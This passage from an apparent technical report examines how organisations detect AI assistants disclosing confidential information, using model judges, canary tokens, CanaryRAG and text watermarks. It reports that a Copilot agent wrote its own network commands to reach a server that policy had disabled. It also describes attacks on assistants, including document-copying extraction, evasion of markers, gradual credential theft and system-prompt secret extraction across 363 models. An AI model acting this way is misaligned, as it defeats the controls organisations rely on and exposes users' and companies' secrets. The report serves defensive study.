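People checked the explicit judge's verdicts on 120 conversations in which an attacker tried to extract either a patient's family history or details of a job candidate's calendar. The judge found 66 of the 68 leaks and raised no false alarms. Both leaks it missed were of family history. The assistant had stated the facts, but the judge required more information before giving a high score. Mentions of other, hypothetical illnesses could lower its score in such cases.

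This is a strong result, but only 52 of the conversations contained no leak. With no false alarms in 52 cases, the actual false positive rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence. The choice of judge may also matter. When Das and colleagues compared judges built on different models, exact agreement on scores was as low as 68%.

The guesser in the implicit test made more mistakes. It assigned a mental health condition to every patient who had none, often because the conversation mentioned common conditions in general terms. The test discards these guesses because they are wrong, but an investigator who did not know the truth could mistake them for leaks.

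The implicit test would suit the possible answer that offered Marsh only the advice "a lease that ends in March". An investigator could show a model Marsh's question and this answer, and ask 20 times what the company might be planning. If 18 of the replies named a closure in March, the answer would have implied the secret. The investigator should repeat the test without the answer, because the model might guess a closure from the question alone.

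### Why most flags are false when disclosures are rare

Suppose an assistant gives a million answers, 100 of which are disclosures. A detector with 95% recall flags 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless answers. Less than 1% of the 10,094 flagged answers are then real disclosures. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises this share to about 9%.

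In general, if *π* is the share of answers that are disclosures, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

A second review stage can help a lot. The lower half of the table adds a hypothetical reviewer who checks every flagged answer, recognises 90% of the real disclosures among them and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. The reviewer could be a stronger model with access to the memo, or a person.

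| | First detector's false positive rate: 1% | First detector's false positive rate: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Real disclosures flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| Real disclosures left after review | 86 | 86 |
| Harmless answers left after review | 100 | 10 |
| Precision after review | 46% | 90% |

At two minutes per answer, a person would need 336 hours to read all 10,094 flagged answers. If a model did the second review, the person would have only 186 left to read, which would take about six hours. The model would miss nine or ten disclosures, on top of the five that the first detector missed.

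This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Two models may well make the same mistakes, for example by treating a question about an office that closed last year as a leak of the new plan. If the reviewer confirmed 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, precision after review in the first column would fall from 46% to 8%.

El Yagoubi and colleagues' combined detector had a precision of about 95%, but about half of their test material contained leaks. With the same recall and false positive rate, it would find 93 disclosures in the million answers and flag about 48,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 500 would be a disclosure.

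The false positive rate would have to be below 0.01% for half of all flags to be real without a second review. Showing that a detector is this accurate requires testing it on about 30,000 harmless answers with no false alarms. Feng and Stiller's material included only about 20,000 answers without a leak, and the other tests of model judges described here used at most about a thousand pieces of text. None of these tests is large enough to show that a judge could search a large log on its own.

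Checking only the conversations in which the assistant opened restricted documents improves precision too. Suppose a complete log shows that it opened them for only 2,000 of the million answers, and all 100 disclosures are among those 2,000. The detector with a 1% false positive rate would then flag 95 disclosures and 19 harmless answers, a precision of 83%.

### Is meaning enough to identify a disclosure?

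A judge may correctly find that an answer states the contents of the memo, but the answer is a disclosure only if the recipient was not entitled to them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* that comparing meanings cannot settle this. They study attacks in which someone questions an assistant repeatedly to copy the private documents it draws on. Searching for matching words fails because the attacker can ask for the text in disguised form. Comparing meanings also fails, because proper answers draw on the same documents and resemble them just as closely, so, they write, "the distinction lies in intent rather than observable meaning".

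Their argument is right about a detector that sees only text. It has to treat "The Leeds office closes in March" the same way whether the assistant writes it to the company secretary or to Marsh, so it will be wrong in one of those cases.

But these two answers differ because the company secretary was entitled to know about the closure and Marsh was not. Intent doesn't explain the difference, since Marsh only wanted advice about a flat and the answer was still a disclosure. An investigator has to guess at intent, whereas organisations keep at least a rough record of who is entitled to what. The natural reply to Xie and colleagues is therefore to add permission data to the judge's input.

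Some benchmarks build permissions into their definition of a leak. *AgentSecBench* (2026) puts a secret marker in a part of the system that the user is not allowed to read, and leaves it out of a matching control test. Because the marker is known to be off limits, the evaluator does not have to judge whether revealing it was appropriate. El Yagoubi and colleagues' lists of the fields each task required serve the same purpose.

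In the Leeds case, it would probably be safest for a model judge to decide only whether an answer conveys the closure, and for an ordinary program to look up whether the recipient was entitled to know about it when the assistant answered. The judge would flag the answers to both Marsh and the company secretary, and the program would clear the answer to the company secretary. The date matters because the same answer to Marsh a day after the public announcement would disclose nothing.

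This method can only be as accurate as its permission data. Wang and colleagues tested something similar on the agents that write answers, attaching to each fact a list of the audiences allowed to receive it. With correct lists, neither GPT-5-mini nor DeepSeek leaked in any of its 48 cases. With errors in 30% of the entries, GPT-5-mini leaked in 11 cases and DeepSeek in 15. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the lists, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 and DeepSeek in 38. A program that checks answers against a wrong list will also reach wrong conclusions, although these tests did not involve judges.

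File permissions are often too broad, so if the program relied on them, it could clear a real disclosure. They can also be too narrow. The facilities manager in Leeds may know all about the closure without having access to the board memo, so an answer that mentions the closure to the manager would look like a disclosure. For an important secret, the company should record who was allowed to know it and from what date, instead of relying on permissions.

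Permission data also does not fully resolve the case that Xie and colleagues study. A firm may be happy for its assistant to give any customer a paragraph from a repair manual, but not for a competitor to collect the whole manual one paragraph at a time. Each answer would pass the permission check even though the total disclosure is improper. To detect this, an investigator would have to add up how much of the manual each account had received over weeks or months, and set a limit beyond which ordinary use becomes unlikely. Someone who spread the questions over many accounts could stay below that limit.

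## What do canary tokens catch, and what do they miss?

A simple text search can find a canary token, so detecting one doesn't depend on a model judge, which can misread an answer. A canary's appearance in an answer is also hard to explain innocently. But a canary works only if the assistant reproduces it along with the content around it, and an assistant that restates a document in its own words will usually omit it.

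### Five kinds of canary

Canaries are older than language models. Security researchers call them "honeytokens", and *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with defining four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. Online services later added links and documents that send an alert when someone opens them. An assistant adds more places to plant a canary, and an alert proves something different in each place.

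| Canary | What an alert proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| String in the operator's instructions | Text from the instructions reached an answer | How much of the instructions came out with it |
| Marker in each retrieved passage | The answer copied part of a marked passage | Whether the recipient was entitled to that passage |
| Fake record among real ones | Someone, or some software, opened the record or repeated its contents | Whether real records went the same way |
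| Credential or link | Someone, or some software, obtained it and used it | Who that was, and how they got it |
| Different marker for each user or customer | Which copy the leaked text came from | Who passed that copy on |

Strings and markers do nothing on their own, so somebody has to search for them. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance for the financial industry, recommends planting them in queries to outside providers' models and watching for them in the models' responses, external logs and internet forums. It calls the method "particularly effective" but gives no measurements. An organisation can easily search its own assistant's answers, but it will miss any strings or markers that appear in private forums it doesn't know about.

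A canary credential or link raises the alert itself when someone uses it. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) describes a canary token for AI agents, a configuration file that points to a decoy server whose tools appear to hand out passwords. The owner can choose to get an alert whenever an agent connects to the server, or only when it calls one of the tools. The alert gives the agent's network address and the name of any tool it called.

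Such an alert proves that an agent found the file and tried the decoy, but not that anyone meant harm. In Thinkst's demonstration, company policy had turned off this kind of server in a code editor, but the editor's Copilot agent wrote its own network commands to reach the decoy because a user had asked it to.

Markers that differ from person to person can link a leaked text to one account if the organisation records who received which marker. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tests a related use, in which a marker planted in a conversation or a server's reply later identifies the session of the AI agent that read it. A text search found every marker that had reached the model. Some never reached it because software often cleans up a web page before a model reads it. Ordinary clean-up programs kept almost all the visible markers, but when a language model did the clean-up, some survived little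 more than 60% of the time.

A canary can also be recognizable by its meaning instead of its exact characters. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses random strings, rare words and false facts, such as a statement that the sun rises in the west. Unlike a random string, a false fact can survive rewording, but a text search may then miss it, so the investigator again needs a model judge. In a workplace, a believable false fact could mislead the staff who receive it. Other researchers have tried planting whole watermarked documents.

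### Could a match be a coincidence?

Suppose a canary has the same format as Feng and Stiller's codes, with 16 characters, each chosen at random from 32 symbols. Since 32 is 2⁵, the number of possible strings is

32¹⁶ = (2⁵)¹⁶ = 2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴.

If an investigator searches 20 million answers of about 1,000 characters each, there are about 20 billion places where a match could begin. Even if every answer consisted entirely of random characters from the same 32 symbols, the chance of an accidental match would be about

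(2 × 10¹⁰) / 2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or one in 60 trillion. With a million different canaries it would still be only one in 60 million. Real answers consist mostly of ordinary words, so the true chance is lower still.

Short canaries are more likely to match unrelated text by accident. Eight hexadecimal characters, each with 16 possible values, allow only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) strings. The same calculation gives about five accidental matches in a log full of random hexadecimal text. Few logs look like that, but using a longer string has no drawback.

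The calculation rules out chance but not every innocent explanation. A user entitled to see a marked passage may have pasted it into a question, and the assistant may have repeated it. A tester may have copied the canary into another document. The investigator should therefore read the prompt before treating a match as a disclosure. The organisation should keep its list of canaries where the assistant cannot retrieve it.

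### Instructions that leak without their canary

A canary in the operator's instructions is the easiest kind to set up. The free software package pytector generates 16 random characters, adds them to the instructions and searches each answer for an exact match. However, a model can reveal its instructions but omit those characters.

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested two free tools, Vigil and Rebuff, that place a canary before the instructions. They used 11,000 prompts, in 11 groups, that had made an assistant built on GPT-3.5 reveal its instructions. Vigil's canary check caught none of the leaks, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% in any group. Gakh and Bahsi suggest that the model did not treat the canary as part of its instructions, or interpreted the symbols around it as code comment markers. Moving the canary to the middle of the instructions hardly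 helped.

Changing the wording helped much more. Gakh and Bahsi added a sentence to Rebuff's version telling the model that the string was a secret, to be included only if someone asked for its instructions. Rebuff then caught 72% of the leaks overall, ranging from 41% to 94% across the groups. Models newer than GPT-3.5 may behave differently, so an organisation needs to test its canary on the model it uses.

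pytector tells the model never to repeat the string in any response. A model that obeyed this but gave away the rest of its instructions would raise no alert. Gakh and Bahsi mention a simple alternative, which is to search the answers for the instructions themselves. This takes more computing but does not depend on whether the model includes a canary.

### Markers in retrieved passages

Xie and colleagues argue that meaning alone cannot reveal an attack, and they propose canaries as the solution. Their system, CanaryRAG, is designed to detect repeated questioning used to copy an assistant's private documents.

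CanaryRAG inserts random strings at the start of sentences in the passages the assistant retrieves, before the model reads them. A model that copies a passage tends to copy the strings too, but a model that answers normally almost always leaves them out because they are unrelated to the user's question.

The software checks the answer while the model is still writing it. It divides the text into blocks and searches each block together with the one before, because a marker can be split between them. For example, if one block ends with "has agreed [q7" and the next begins with "Z] to close", the marker "[q7Z]" appears only when the two are joined. The software releases a block to the user only if it finds no marker, and otherwise stops the answer.

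A user who knows about the markers may try to keep them out of the answer. CanaryRAG therefore starts a second run in parallel, which the user never sees. A model receives the user's question and a marked passage, along with an instruction to copy the passage out. This time the markers should appear. If too few do, something in the user's question has probably interfered with the copying. If *a* is the number of different markers in the answer, *b* the number in the second run's output and *κ* the minimum expected there, CanaryRAG raises an alert when

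*a* ≥ 1 or *b* < *κ*.

In most tests, *κ* was one less than the number of markers planted, since models do not copy perfectly.

Xie and colleagues measured detection on a medical assistant, with and without the second run.

| Attacker | Detected without the second run | Detected with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not try to avoid detection | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Tries to avoid detection, first combination of methods | 51.8% | 94.1% |
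| Tries to avoid detection, second combination of methods | 23.4% | 95.6% |

The second run is essential against an attacker who knows about the markers. Against an attacker who doesn't, it adds only one percentage point, and that gain may not be real, because another test in the paper gives 98.2% for what appears to be the same full system.

On harmless questions, the false positive rate was 0.08% for an assistant using Wikipedia articles, 0.13% for the medical assistant and 0.15% for one using biomedical research. The quality of the answers hardly changed.

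As with other detectors, most alerts would still be false where attacks are rare. With 100 attempts to copy documents in a million questions, as few as 6% of alerts could be real. Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after several alerts. At a false positive rate of 0.15%, a harmless user who asks 100 questions has about a 0.05% chance of causing three or more alerts. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but an employee whose job involves quoting documents could set off one after another.

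An investigator should also give more weight to an alert from a marker in the answer than to one from a marker missing in the second run. A marker in the answer is direct evidence of copying that anyone can check. The missing marker is only a sign that the question was unusual, and it does not show what the user received.

CanaryRAG also greatly reduced copying. One attack recovered 97.4% of the medical assistant's passages without it and 1.6% with it, even though the researchers let the attacker continue after each alert, for up to 1,500 attempts. In the worst of six tests, an attack still recovered 8.8%. A passage counted as recovered only if the output closely resembled it in both wording and meaning, so an answer that gave away every fact in new words could count as a success for the defence.

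The second run raises total computing to 1.90 times that of an unprotected assistant, on average. Users hardly notice, because the two runs happen at the same time. The assistants used small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the second run used a 7-billion-parameter model. With a much larger main model, the second run would add proportionally less computing. But the method relies on an evasive question affecting both models in the same way, and the tests do not show whether this holds when one model is far more capable than the other.

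Xie and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit, which is that they aim to prevent large-scale copying "rather than to guarantee the privacy of any individual fact". They also advise against putting highly confidential material, such as trade secrets, into any system of this kind.

An organisation could use the same markers in a later audit by searching its stored answers for them. It would have to record which markers it put in each passage, and use different markers for each document if it wanted to know which one had leaked. CanaryRAG does not need different markers because it only decides whether to stop an answer. The organisation would also have to save the output of each second run, or the audit would have only the weaker of the two checks.

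### Fake credentials

An assistant that uses other software may have real passwords or access keys in its context. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, study the effect of placing fake ones beside them. If there are *m* real credentials and *k* fake ones, an attacker takes one at random, and the detector misses a leaked fake with probability *β*, the chance of an alert is

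*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*).

With one real key, four fakes and a 1% miss rate, this is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. The formula fails if the attacker can tell which key is real, for instance because the context includes a description of what the real key opens.

Laboratory results were worse than this example. A text search for the fakes detected 30% of single-message attacks, with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. When attackers extracted credentials a little at a time over 20 turns, the search detected only 6% of 50 conversations. A program that added up signs of leakage over the whole conversation detected 90%. Chauhan and Revankar call their results preliminary and wrote the 50 conversations themselves. Still, it makes sense that a search for a complete string fails when no single answer contains it.

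### A planted secret in 363 models

Researchers can also use a planted secret to test a model. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tried this on 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They put a random 16-character code into each model's instructions, with an order never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to persuade the model to reveal the code. They counted only an exact copy as a leak.

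The agent obtained the code from 296 models (82%) and failed with 50. The researchers discarded another 17 that they could not test with text prompts, for example because the models produced only audio. Excluding those 17, the disclosure rate was 86%. Newer models from the largest companies did better. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed the code, but Claude Opus 5.5 and all eight GPT-6 entries in the catalogue did not.

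The 82% figure is the share of models that leaked the code at least once, not the share of conversations in which a model would leak it. The other 50 models might still have leaked it under a different approach. A model might also protect a patient's record better or worse than it protected this code, which had no meaning. The test did not count partial, encoded or paraphrased leaks.

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also tested models on their own, without the retrieval, tools or memory of a deployed assistant. A company's assistant might leak less because a filter checks its answers, or more because it reads documents that outsiders can edit. The catalogue is not a random sample either, and a little-used role-playing model counts as much as a popular one.

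The audit is good evidence for the researchers' advice that operators should not put secrets in a model's instructions, but weaker evidence that a canary there would expose a leak. The agent was trying to get the code itself, whereas someone who wants a confidential pricing rule will ask about prices, and the answer may not include the canary. A company could plant secrets in its own assistant to measure how many leaks its detectors miss.

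### Evidence from real use

There seems to be no published case of a canary revealing that a real assistant gave a user restricted content. Companies may have found such leaks and not reported them, or few may have planted canaries where an assistant would find them. The closest published cases involve other kinds of leak.

In the largest study, the security firm Dragos planted canaries in two million prompts and uncovered breaches at three AI providers, according to Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). The firm also found that providers had ignored "Zero Data Retention" settings, which are supposed to stop them from keeping prompts. *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that each prompt carried its own fake secrets, which attackers then used, and that OpenRouter removed three providers.

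These were thefts of prompts from the providers, not leaks in an assistant's answers, but they still show that canaries can reveal things that don't appear in a customer's own logs. Every prompt had different secrets, so the use of a secret would also have shown which prompt it came from.

In another case, a fake record reportedly did appear in an AI product's answers. Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three other firms for allegedly taking its content without permission. According to Engadget's *Reddit sues Perplexity and three other companies for allegedly using its content*, Reddit says it created a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and that Perplexity's product returned its contents within hours. NDTV reports that all four companies reject the allegations. If Reddit's account is correct, the post is strong evidence of where Perplexity's product got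 its text. It does not show a breach of confidence, because the dispute is about copying posts that people wrote for the public.

*From Lure to Alert* (O'Donnell, 2026) describes a trial closer to ordinary office work. O'Donnell, a security engineer at Microsoft, planted 50 fake emails in Microsoft 365 mailboxes. The emails contained words a thief might search for, such as "payroll", and sat in hidden folders that a search could still reach. Reading one left an entry in the audit log, so the method did not depend on anyone clicking a link. The trial produced three alerts in three months. Two were harmless, and the third was a real incident that came two days after the company began processing an employee's departure.

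A second trial failed because O'Donnell had removed the fake emails containing "invoice" and "wire", the only two words the intruder searched for. Both trials tested access to mailboxes, not an assistant's answers. They suggest that a few decoys can produce useful alerts with little effort, but that success depends on guessing what someone will look for.

### Why canaries raise no alert in the Leeds case

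Suppose the company in the Leeds example had used all five kinds of canary. The assistant told Marsh to take a short lease "because the Leeds office closes in March". A string in the assistant's instructions would not have appeared, because the assistant revealed nothing from them. Markers in the board memo and a marker unique to Marsh would also have been missing, because the assistant repeated the fact but not the memo's wording.

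CanaryRAG's second run would not have helped. Marsh was not trying to hide anything, so nothing in the question would have interfered with the copying. The markers would have appeared in the second run but not in the answer, as in normal use, so CanaryRAG would have let the answer through.

A fake password in the memo would have been useless because Marsh wanted housing advice and had no reason to try it. The formula for fake credentials does not apply either, because it assumes that an attacker picks at random, while a search for the Leeds office leads the assistant to the document about Leeds. If the company had planted a fake memo with a false closing date, that date might have appeared in the answer, but Marsh could then have signed a lease based on it.

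A decoy could still have revealed the underlying fault, which was that the assistant could read board papers while serving someone outside the board. The company could have placed a harmless fake document about the Leeds office in the board's folder and checked Copilot's audit log for the document's identifier. If it had appeared under Marsh's name, the company would have known that the permissions had failed, perhaps before anyone asked about a lease.

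## Can a watermark show where leaked text came from?

A watermark spreads its signal over many ordinary words, so part of it can remain after the text changes, whereas an assistant can drop a canary string by leaving out a few characters. An organisation can watermark the assistant's answers, which lets an investigator test whether the assistant wrote a text found on a forum. It can also watermark the source documents, which lets the investigator test whether an assistant drew on them. Both tests need long passages with little rewriting, so neither would work on Marsh's eleven-word answer.

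### How the green-list method works

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and uses those probabilities to pick a token at random. A green-list watermark changes the scores in three steps.

1. The software puts a secret key and the previous token through a hash function, and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The share of green tokens is γ, often a half.
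2. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token.
3. The model picks a token using the new scores, and the software makes new lists for the next one.

The effect depends on how probable the green tokens already were. If δ is 2 and the green tokens together had a 50% chance, the extra score raises it to 88%. But if one red token already had a 99.9% chance, the chance of a green one rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The watermark therefore appears mostly in words that could easily have been replaced, such as "because", and hardly at all in names, dates and figures, which are often the secret in a confidentiality case.

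To test a text, an investigator with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. This requires neither the model nor the user's question. If *T* is the number of tokens and *G* the number of green ones, text from another source should have *G* close to γ*T*. The test measures the excess in standard deviations:

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a 200-token answer contains 130 green tokens. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so *z* is 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. The probability *p* that unmarked text would score this high is about 0.00001.

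Suppose someone rewrites half the answer, so that tokens in that half are green only by chance. The untouched half still has about 65 green tokens and the rewritten half has about 50. *G* is then about 115, and *z* falls to 2.1. About one in 59 unmarked texts would score at least that high. How much that matters depends on how many texts the investigator tests.

| Threshold for *z* | Chance of a false alarm per text | False alarms in a million unmarked texts |
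|---|---|---|
| 2.12 | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 4.00 | 0.003% | 32 |
| 4.24 | 0.001% | 11 |
| 5.00 | 0.00003% | 0.3 |

A *z* of 2.1 is modest evidence if the investigator already has one suspicious text, but almost worthless in a scan of a million texts. A longer text can make up for a weaker signal. After the rewrite, 57.5% of the tokens are green, and at that rate the text would need 800 tokens to reach a *z* of 4.24 again, because halving the excess of green tokens over chance quadruples the length required.

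Detection fails on very short answers even if nobody edits them. Marsh's answer might contain 13 tokens. If every one were green, *z* would be only 3.6, below the common threshold of 4.

### Early schemes and their weakness

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the method above in 2023, and researchers call it KGW. Each list depends on the previous token, so changing one token also changes the list for the next, and a single edit can damage the mark at both tokens. Unigram, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by using the same two lists throughout. But the less the lists depend on nearby tokens, the more easily somebody can work them out by questioning the assistant repeatedly, and then forge the mark.

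In 2024, *Nature* published a paper on SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google uses in its own products. It chooses each token by putting several candidates through elimination rounds decided by secret numbers, rather than by raising the scores of tokens on a green list.

These schemes can work very well on unaltered text. Liang and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods against twelve kinds of attack. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) reports that SynthID-Text's recall in those tests fell from 99.8% on clean text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. One paraphrase by ChatGPT brought every method below 30%. Results also varied between models. Under the same attack, KGW's recall was 85.8% with one model and 33.4% with another, so an organisation can't rely on a figure measured on someone else's assistant.

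Tamim and Khan then ran their own tests of whether watermark evidence would meet US federal courts' standards for scientific evidence. They generated 30 watermarked texts with each of KGW, Unigram and an open-source version of SynthID-Text, and had a small model paraphrase them. Among paraphrases of texts the detector had originally flagged, the watermark disappeared in all 100 for KGW, all 41 for Unigram and 58 of 59 for SynthID-Text.

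This overstates the case against watermarks, because the texts were only 50 tokens long. If half the vocabulary is green, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens to reach a *z* of 4. So even before the paraphrasing, the detectors found only nine of the marked texts for KGW, five for Unigram and six for SynthID-Text. All 200 rewrites came from these 20 texts. Google's production version of SynthID-Text may also perform better than the open-source one.

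The SynthID-Text detector falsely flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts that had been paraphrased (5.4%), including a standard sentence from typing tests. A company that accused an employee based on such a match could easily be wrong.

### Newer tests on longer texts

A watermark is easier to detect in longer texts, but still not reliably after a paraphrase. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested 200-token passages with a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. After one paraphrase, 32% of the passages with its own watermark and 25% of those with a rival one were still detectable. After three rounds of paraphrasing, the figures were 17% and 12%.

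*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports higher recall after paraphrasing, 34.9% for one model and 57.0% for another, with at most 1.1% of innocent text flagged. In the tests for *VOW* (2026), no scheme was reliably detectable after paraphrasing, though replacing words with synonyms weakened detection much less.

OpenAI has released figures for a watermark it is adding to its products. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company can detect the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. Detection falls to 17% when a quarter of the words change.

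By the formula above, that drop corresponds to losing a little over half of the signal, rather than a quarter. Lists that depend on the two previous tokens would have this effect, because a token then keeps its mark only if it and the two tokens before it are unchanged, and 0.75³ is about 42%. This is only an inference from the two figures, and OpenAI's method may work differently.

An output watermark is most useful when somebody copies a long answer and posts it with few changes. For example, a detector might find a clear match if an employee pasted the assistant's two-page summary of the board memo into a forum, but it would find none if the employee told a friend that "Leeds is shutting in March".

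### Which assistants mark their text?

Until recently, investigators could seldom expect an assistant's text to carry a watermark, but EU law is changing this. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to make generated text identifiable by machine. The Act's transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers providers a voluntary way to comply that covers text, images, audio and video.

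*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text. On 5 October, OpenAI published *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations". *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI will watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in the EU. Rijo reports that this will happen within weeks. Companies that build their own assistants on OpenAI's models can choose to turn the watermark on.

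A company's assistant may produce unmarked text because its developers never turned on watermarking, so a missing watermark is not evidence that the assistant didn't write the text. The investigator also needs a detector, and OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first. If a provider uses one key for all its customers, a match shows only that one of the provider's models wrote the text. The investigator would still have to find out which customer's assistant produced it.

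### Watermarked source documents

*WARD* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2025) puts the watermark into documents instead of answers. The method is for a data owner, such as a publisher, that suspects another company's assistant of retrieving its articles without permission. Before releasing the articles, the owner has a watermarking model rephrase each one. The owner later asks the suspect assistant an ordinary question about each article. An assistant that has retrieved a marked article tends to reuse short pieces of its wording, which carry some extra green tokens into the answer.

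A single answer rarely contains enough tokens, so the owner joins all the answers and calculates one *z*. WARD uses γ = 0.25 and a threshold of *z* = 4. With 100 answers of 400 tokens each, *T* is 40,000, and the green share only has to rise from 25% to 25.9% to reach the threshold. The detector counts each repeated phrase once to avoid adding the same evidence several times.

The researchers tested WARD with 200 marked articles about invented people and events, which no model could have learned about in training. In the harder version of the test, the assistant's collection also held other articles with many of the same facts. WARD was right in all 60 of these runs, including the 30 in which the collection held none of the marked articles. The runs covered GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B. WARD never needed more than 100 questions, which cost less than $2 per model. Three rival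 methods made mistakes because the assistant could find the same facts in the other articles.

The false alarm rate of 0.003% comes from the formula, and thirty runs without marked articles are too few to confirm it. Still, the lowest *p* in those runs was about 0.002, far from the threshold.

WARD also worked when the assistant was told not to repeat its sources word for word. When software blocked every run of ten tokens taken from the sources, 60 questions were enough. This makes sense because WARD's lists depend on only two neighbouring tokens, so a shared run of three or four words can carry part of the mark. When the researchers made the lists depend on four tokens, accuracy in the harder version fell to 80%. They did not test an operator who paraphrases every answer or document.

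Rephrasing every document is a serious problem for contracts, minutes or anything else whose exact wording matters. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, leave the real documents unchanged and add a few fictional ones. A model picks a real document, extracts its topic, style and length, and invents entities that fit the same subject. A watermarking model then writes an article about them. The owner later asks questions that can be answered only from this article.

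The table shows how often each method detected the use of a medical collection, at a false positive rate of 1%. In the last column, the assistant had instructions to avoid its sources' wording.

| Questions asked | WARD | Canary documents | Canary documents, strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 29.4% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 33.6% | 85.0% | 73.6% |
| 8 | 52.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 12 | 79.2% | 100% | 99.8% |

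With strict instructions, 14 questions were enough to reach 100%. When the owner asked about a single canary document in 14 different ways, recall was 96.6%. These question counts are not comparable with the 100 in WARD's own tests, because the 1% false positive rate used here is about 300 times the rate Jovanović and colleagues used.

The advantage was greatest for a collection of technical questions about mathematical software, where there is little freedom in wording. Ten questions were enough to detect every use of the canary documents, but WARD detected only 4.9%. Rephrasing could also damage the documents. For a collection of Chinese poems, the share of correct answers fell from 90.8% to 71.9% after WARD rephrased the poems, but stayed the same with canary documents.

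### Marks made of facts

*SentinelRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods against an operator who paraphrases the retrieved content before the assistant uses it. After paraphrasing, the answers looked like unmarked text. WARD's *z* fell from 3.40 to −0.44 on medical documents and from 3.99 to −0.27 on financial ones. For the watermarked canary documents, *z* fell from 5.93 to −0.51 on the financial collection.

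Kwok and colleagues propose using invented facts as the watermark, such as an entry for a fictitious drug called Xylophine-9. The owner asks the suspect assistant what the drug is for, and a model judges whether the answer agrees with the planted entry. In the medical collection, assistants gave the planted fact for 47 of 50 entries before paraphrasing and 45 after. The worst result in four collections was a fall from 39 to 26. Assistants without the planted entries matched them in at most 1% of questions, so even 26 matches are overwhelming evidence that an assistant has access to the entries.

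The researchers were promoting a competing method, but their results for WARD fit the other paraphrasing tests and what happened to Marsh, who received the memo's fact without its wording. Invented facts can also fail, because an operator may recognise and remove them. *Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) therefore combines invented facts with marked wording, so that one can survive if the other does not.

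### What changes when a company audits its own assistant?

These methods are meant to show that an outsider's assistant uses a collection of documents. A company investigating its own assistant already knows that the board memo is in the collection, but needs to find out which answer revealed the memo and to whom.

This makes the statistics much less favourable. An outsider can ask 100 new questions and combine the answers, but those answers don't show what Marsh has already read. In tests by Liu and colleagues, recall from a single answer was only 14.8% for WARD and 29.4% for canary documents, at a false positive rate too high for searching a large log. A watermark would be even harder to detect in Marsh's answer, which shares only "the Leeds office" with the memo. If each word's list depends on the two words before it, only "office" could keep its mark.

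Combining answers makes more sense when someone copies a collection gradually, like the competitor who gathers a repair manual one paragraph at a time. The company could join all the answers one account received in a month and calculate a single *z*. A high value would show the account had received a lot of the manual's wording, but an honest mechanic's account might look similar. There seems to be no published test of this use.

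Users' questions can also cause false alarms. Jovanović and colleagues found that questions containing watermarked text greatly increased them, so they wrote their questions from unmarked versions of the documents. A company cannot control what its employees type, so an investigator would have to exclude conversations in which someone pasted part of a marked document.

A company that marks both its documents and its assistant's answers also needs one key for the documents and another for the answers. With a shared key, every answer would test positive, whether or not it drew on a marked document.

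The log is usually better evidence than a watermark because it can list the documents the assistant opened for each answer. A document watermark is useful when that list is missing, as it was during the Copilot logging fault, or when the documents may have reached another company's assistant. Even then, an outsider may be able to test for a document without a watermark. *S-RAG* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that could tell with 94.1% accuracy whether an unmarked medical conversation was in an assistant's collection. The test required the probabilities of the assistant's next words.

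### Different marks for each user or conversation

An ordinary output watermark is the same in every conversation. If the assistant used a different key for each conversation, an investigator could test a leaked text against all the keys, and the matching key would identify the conversation.

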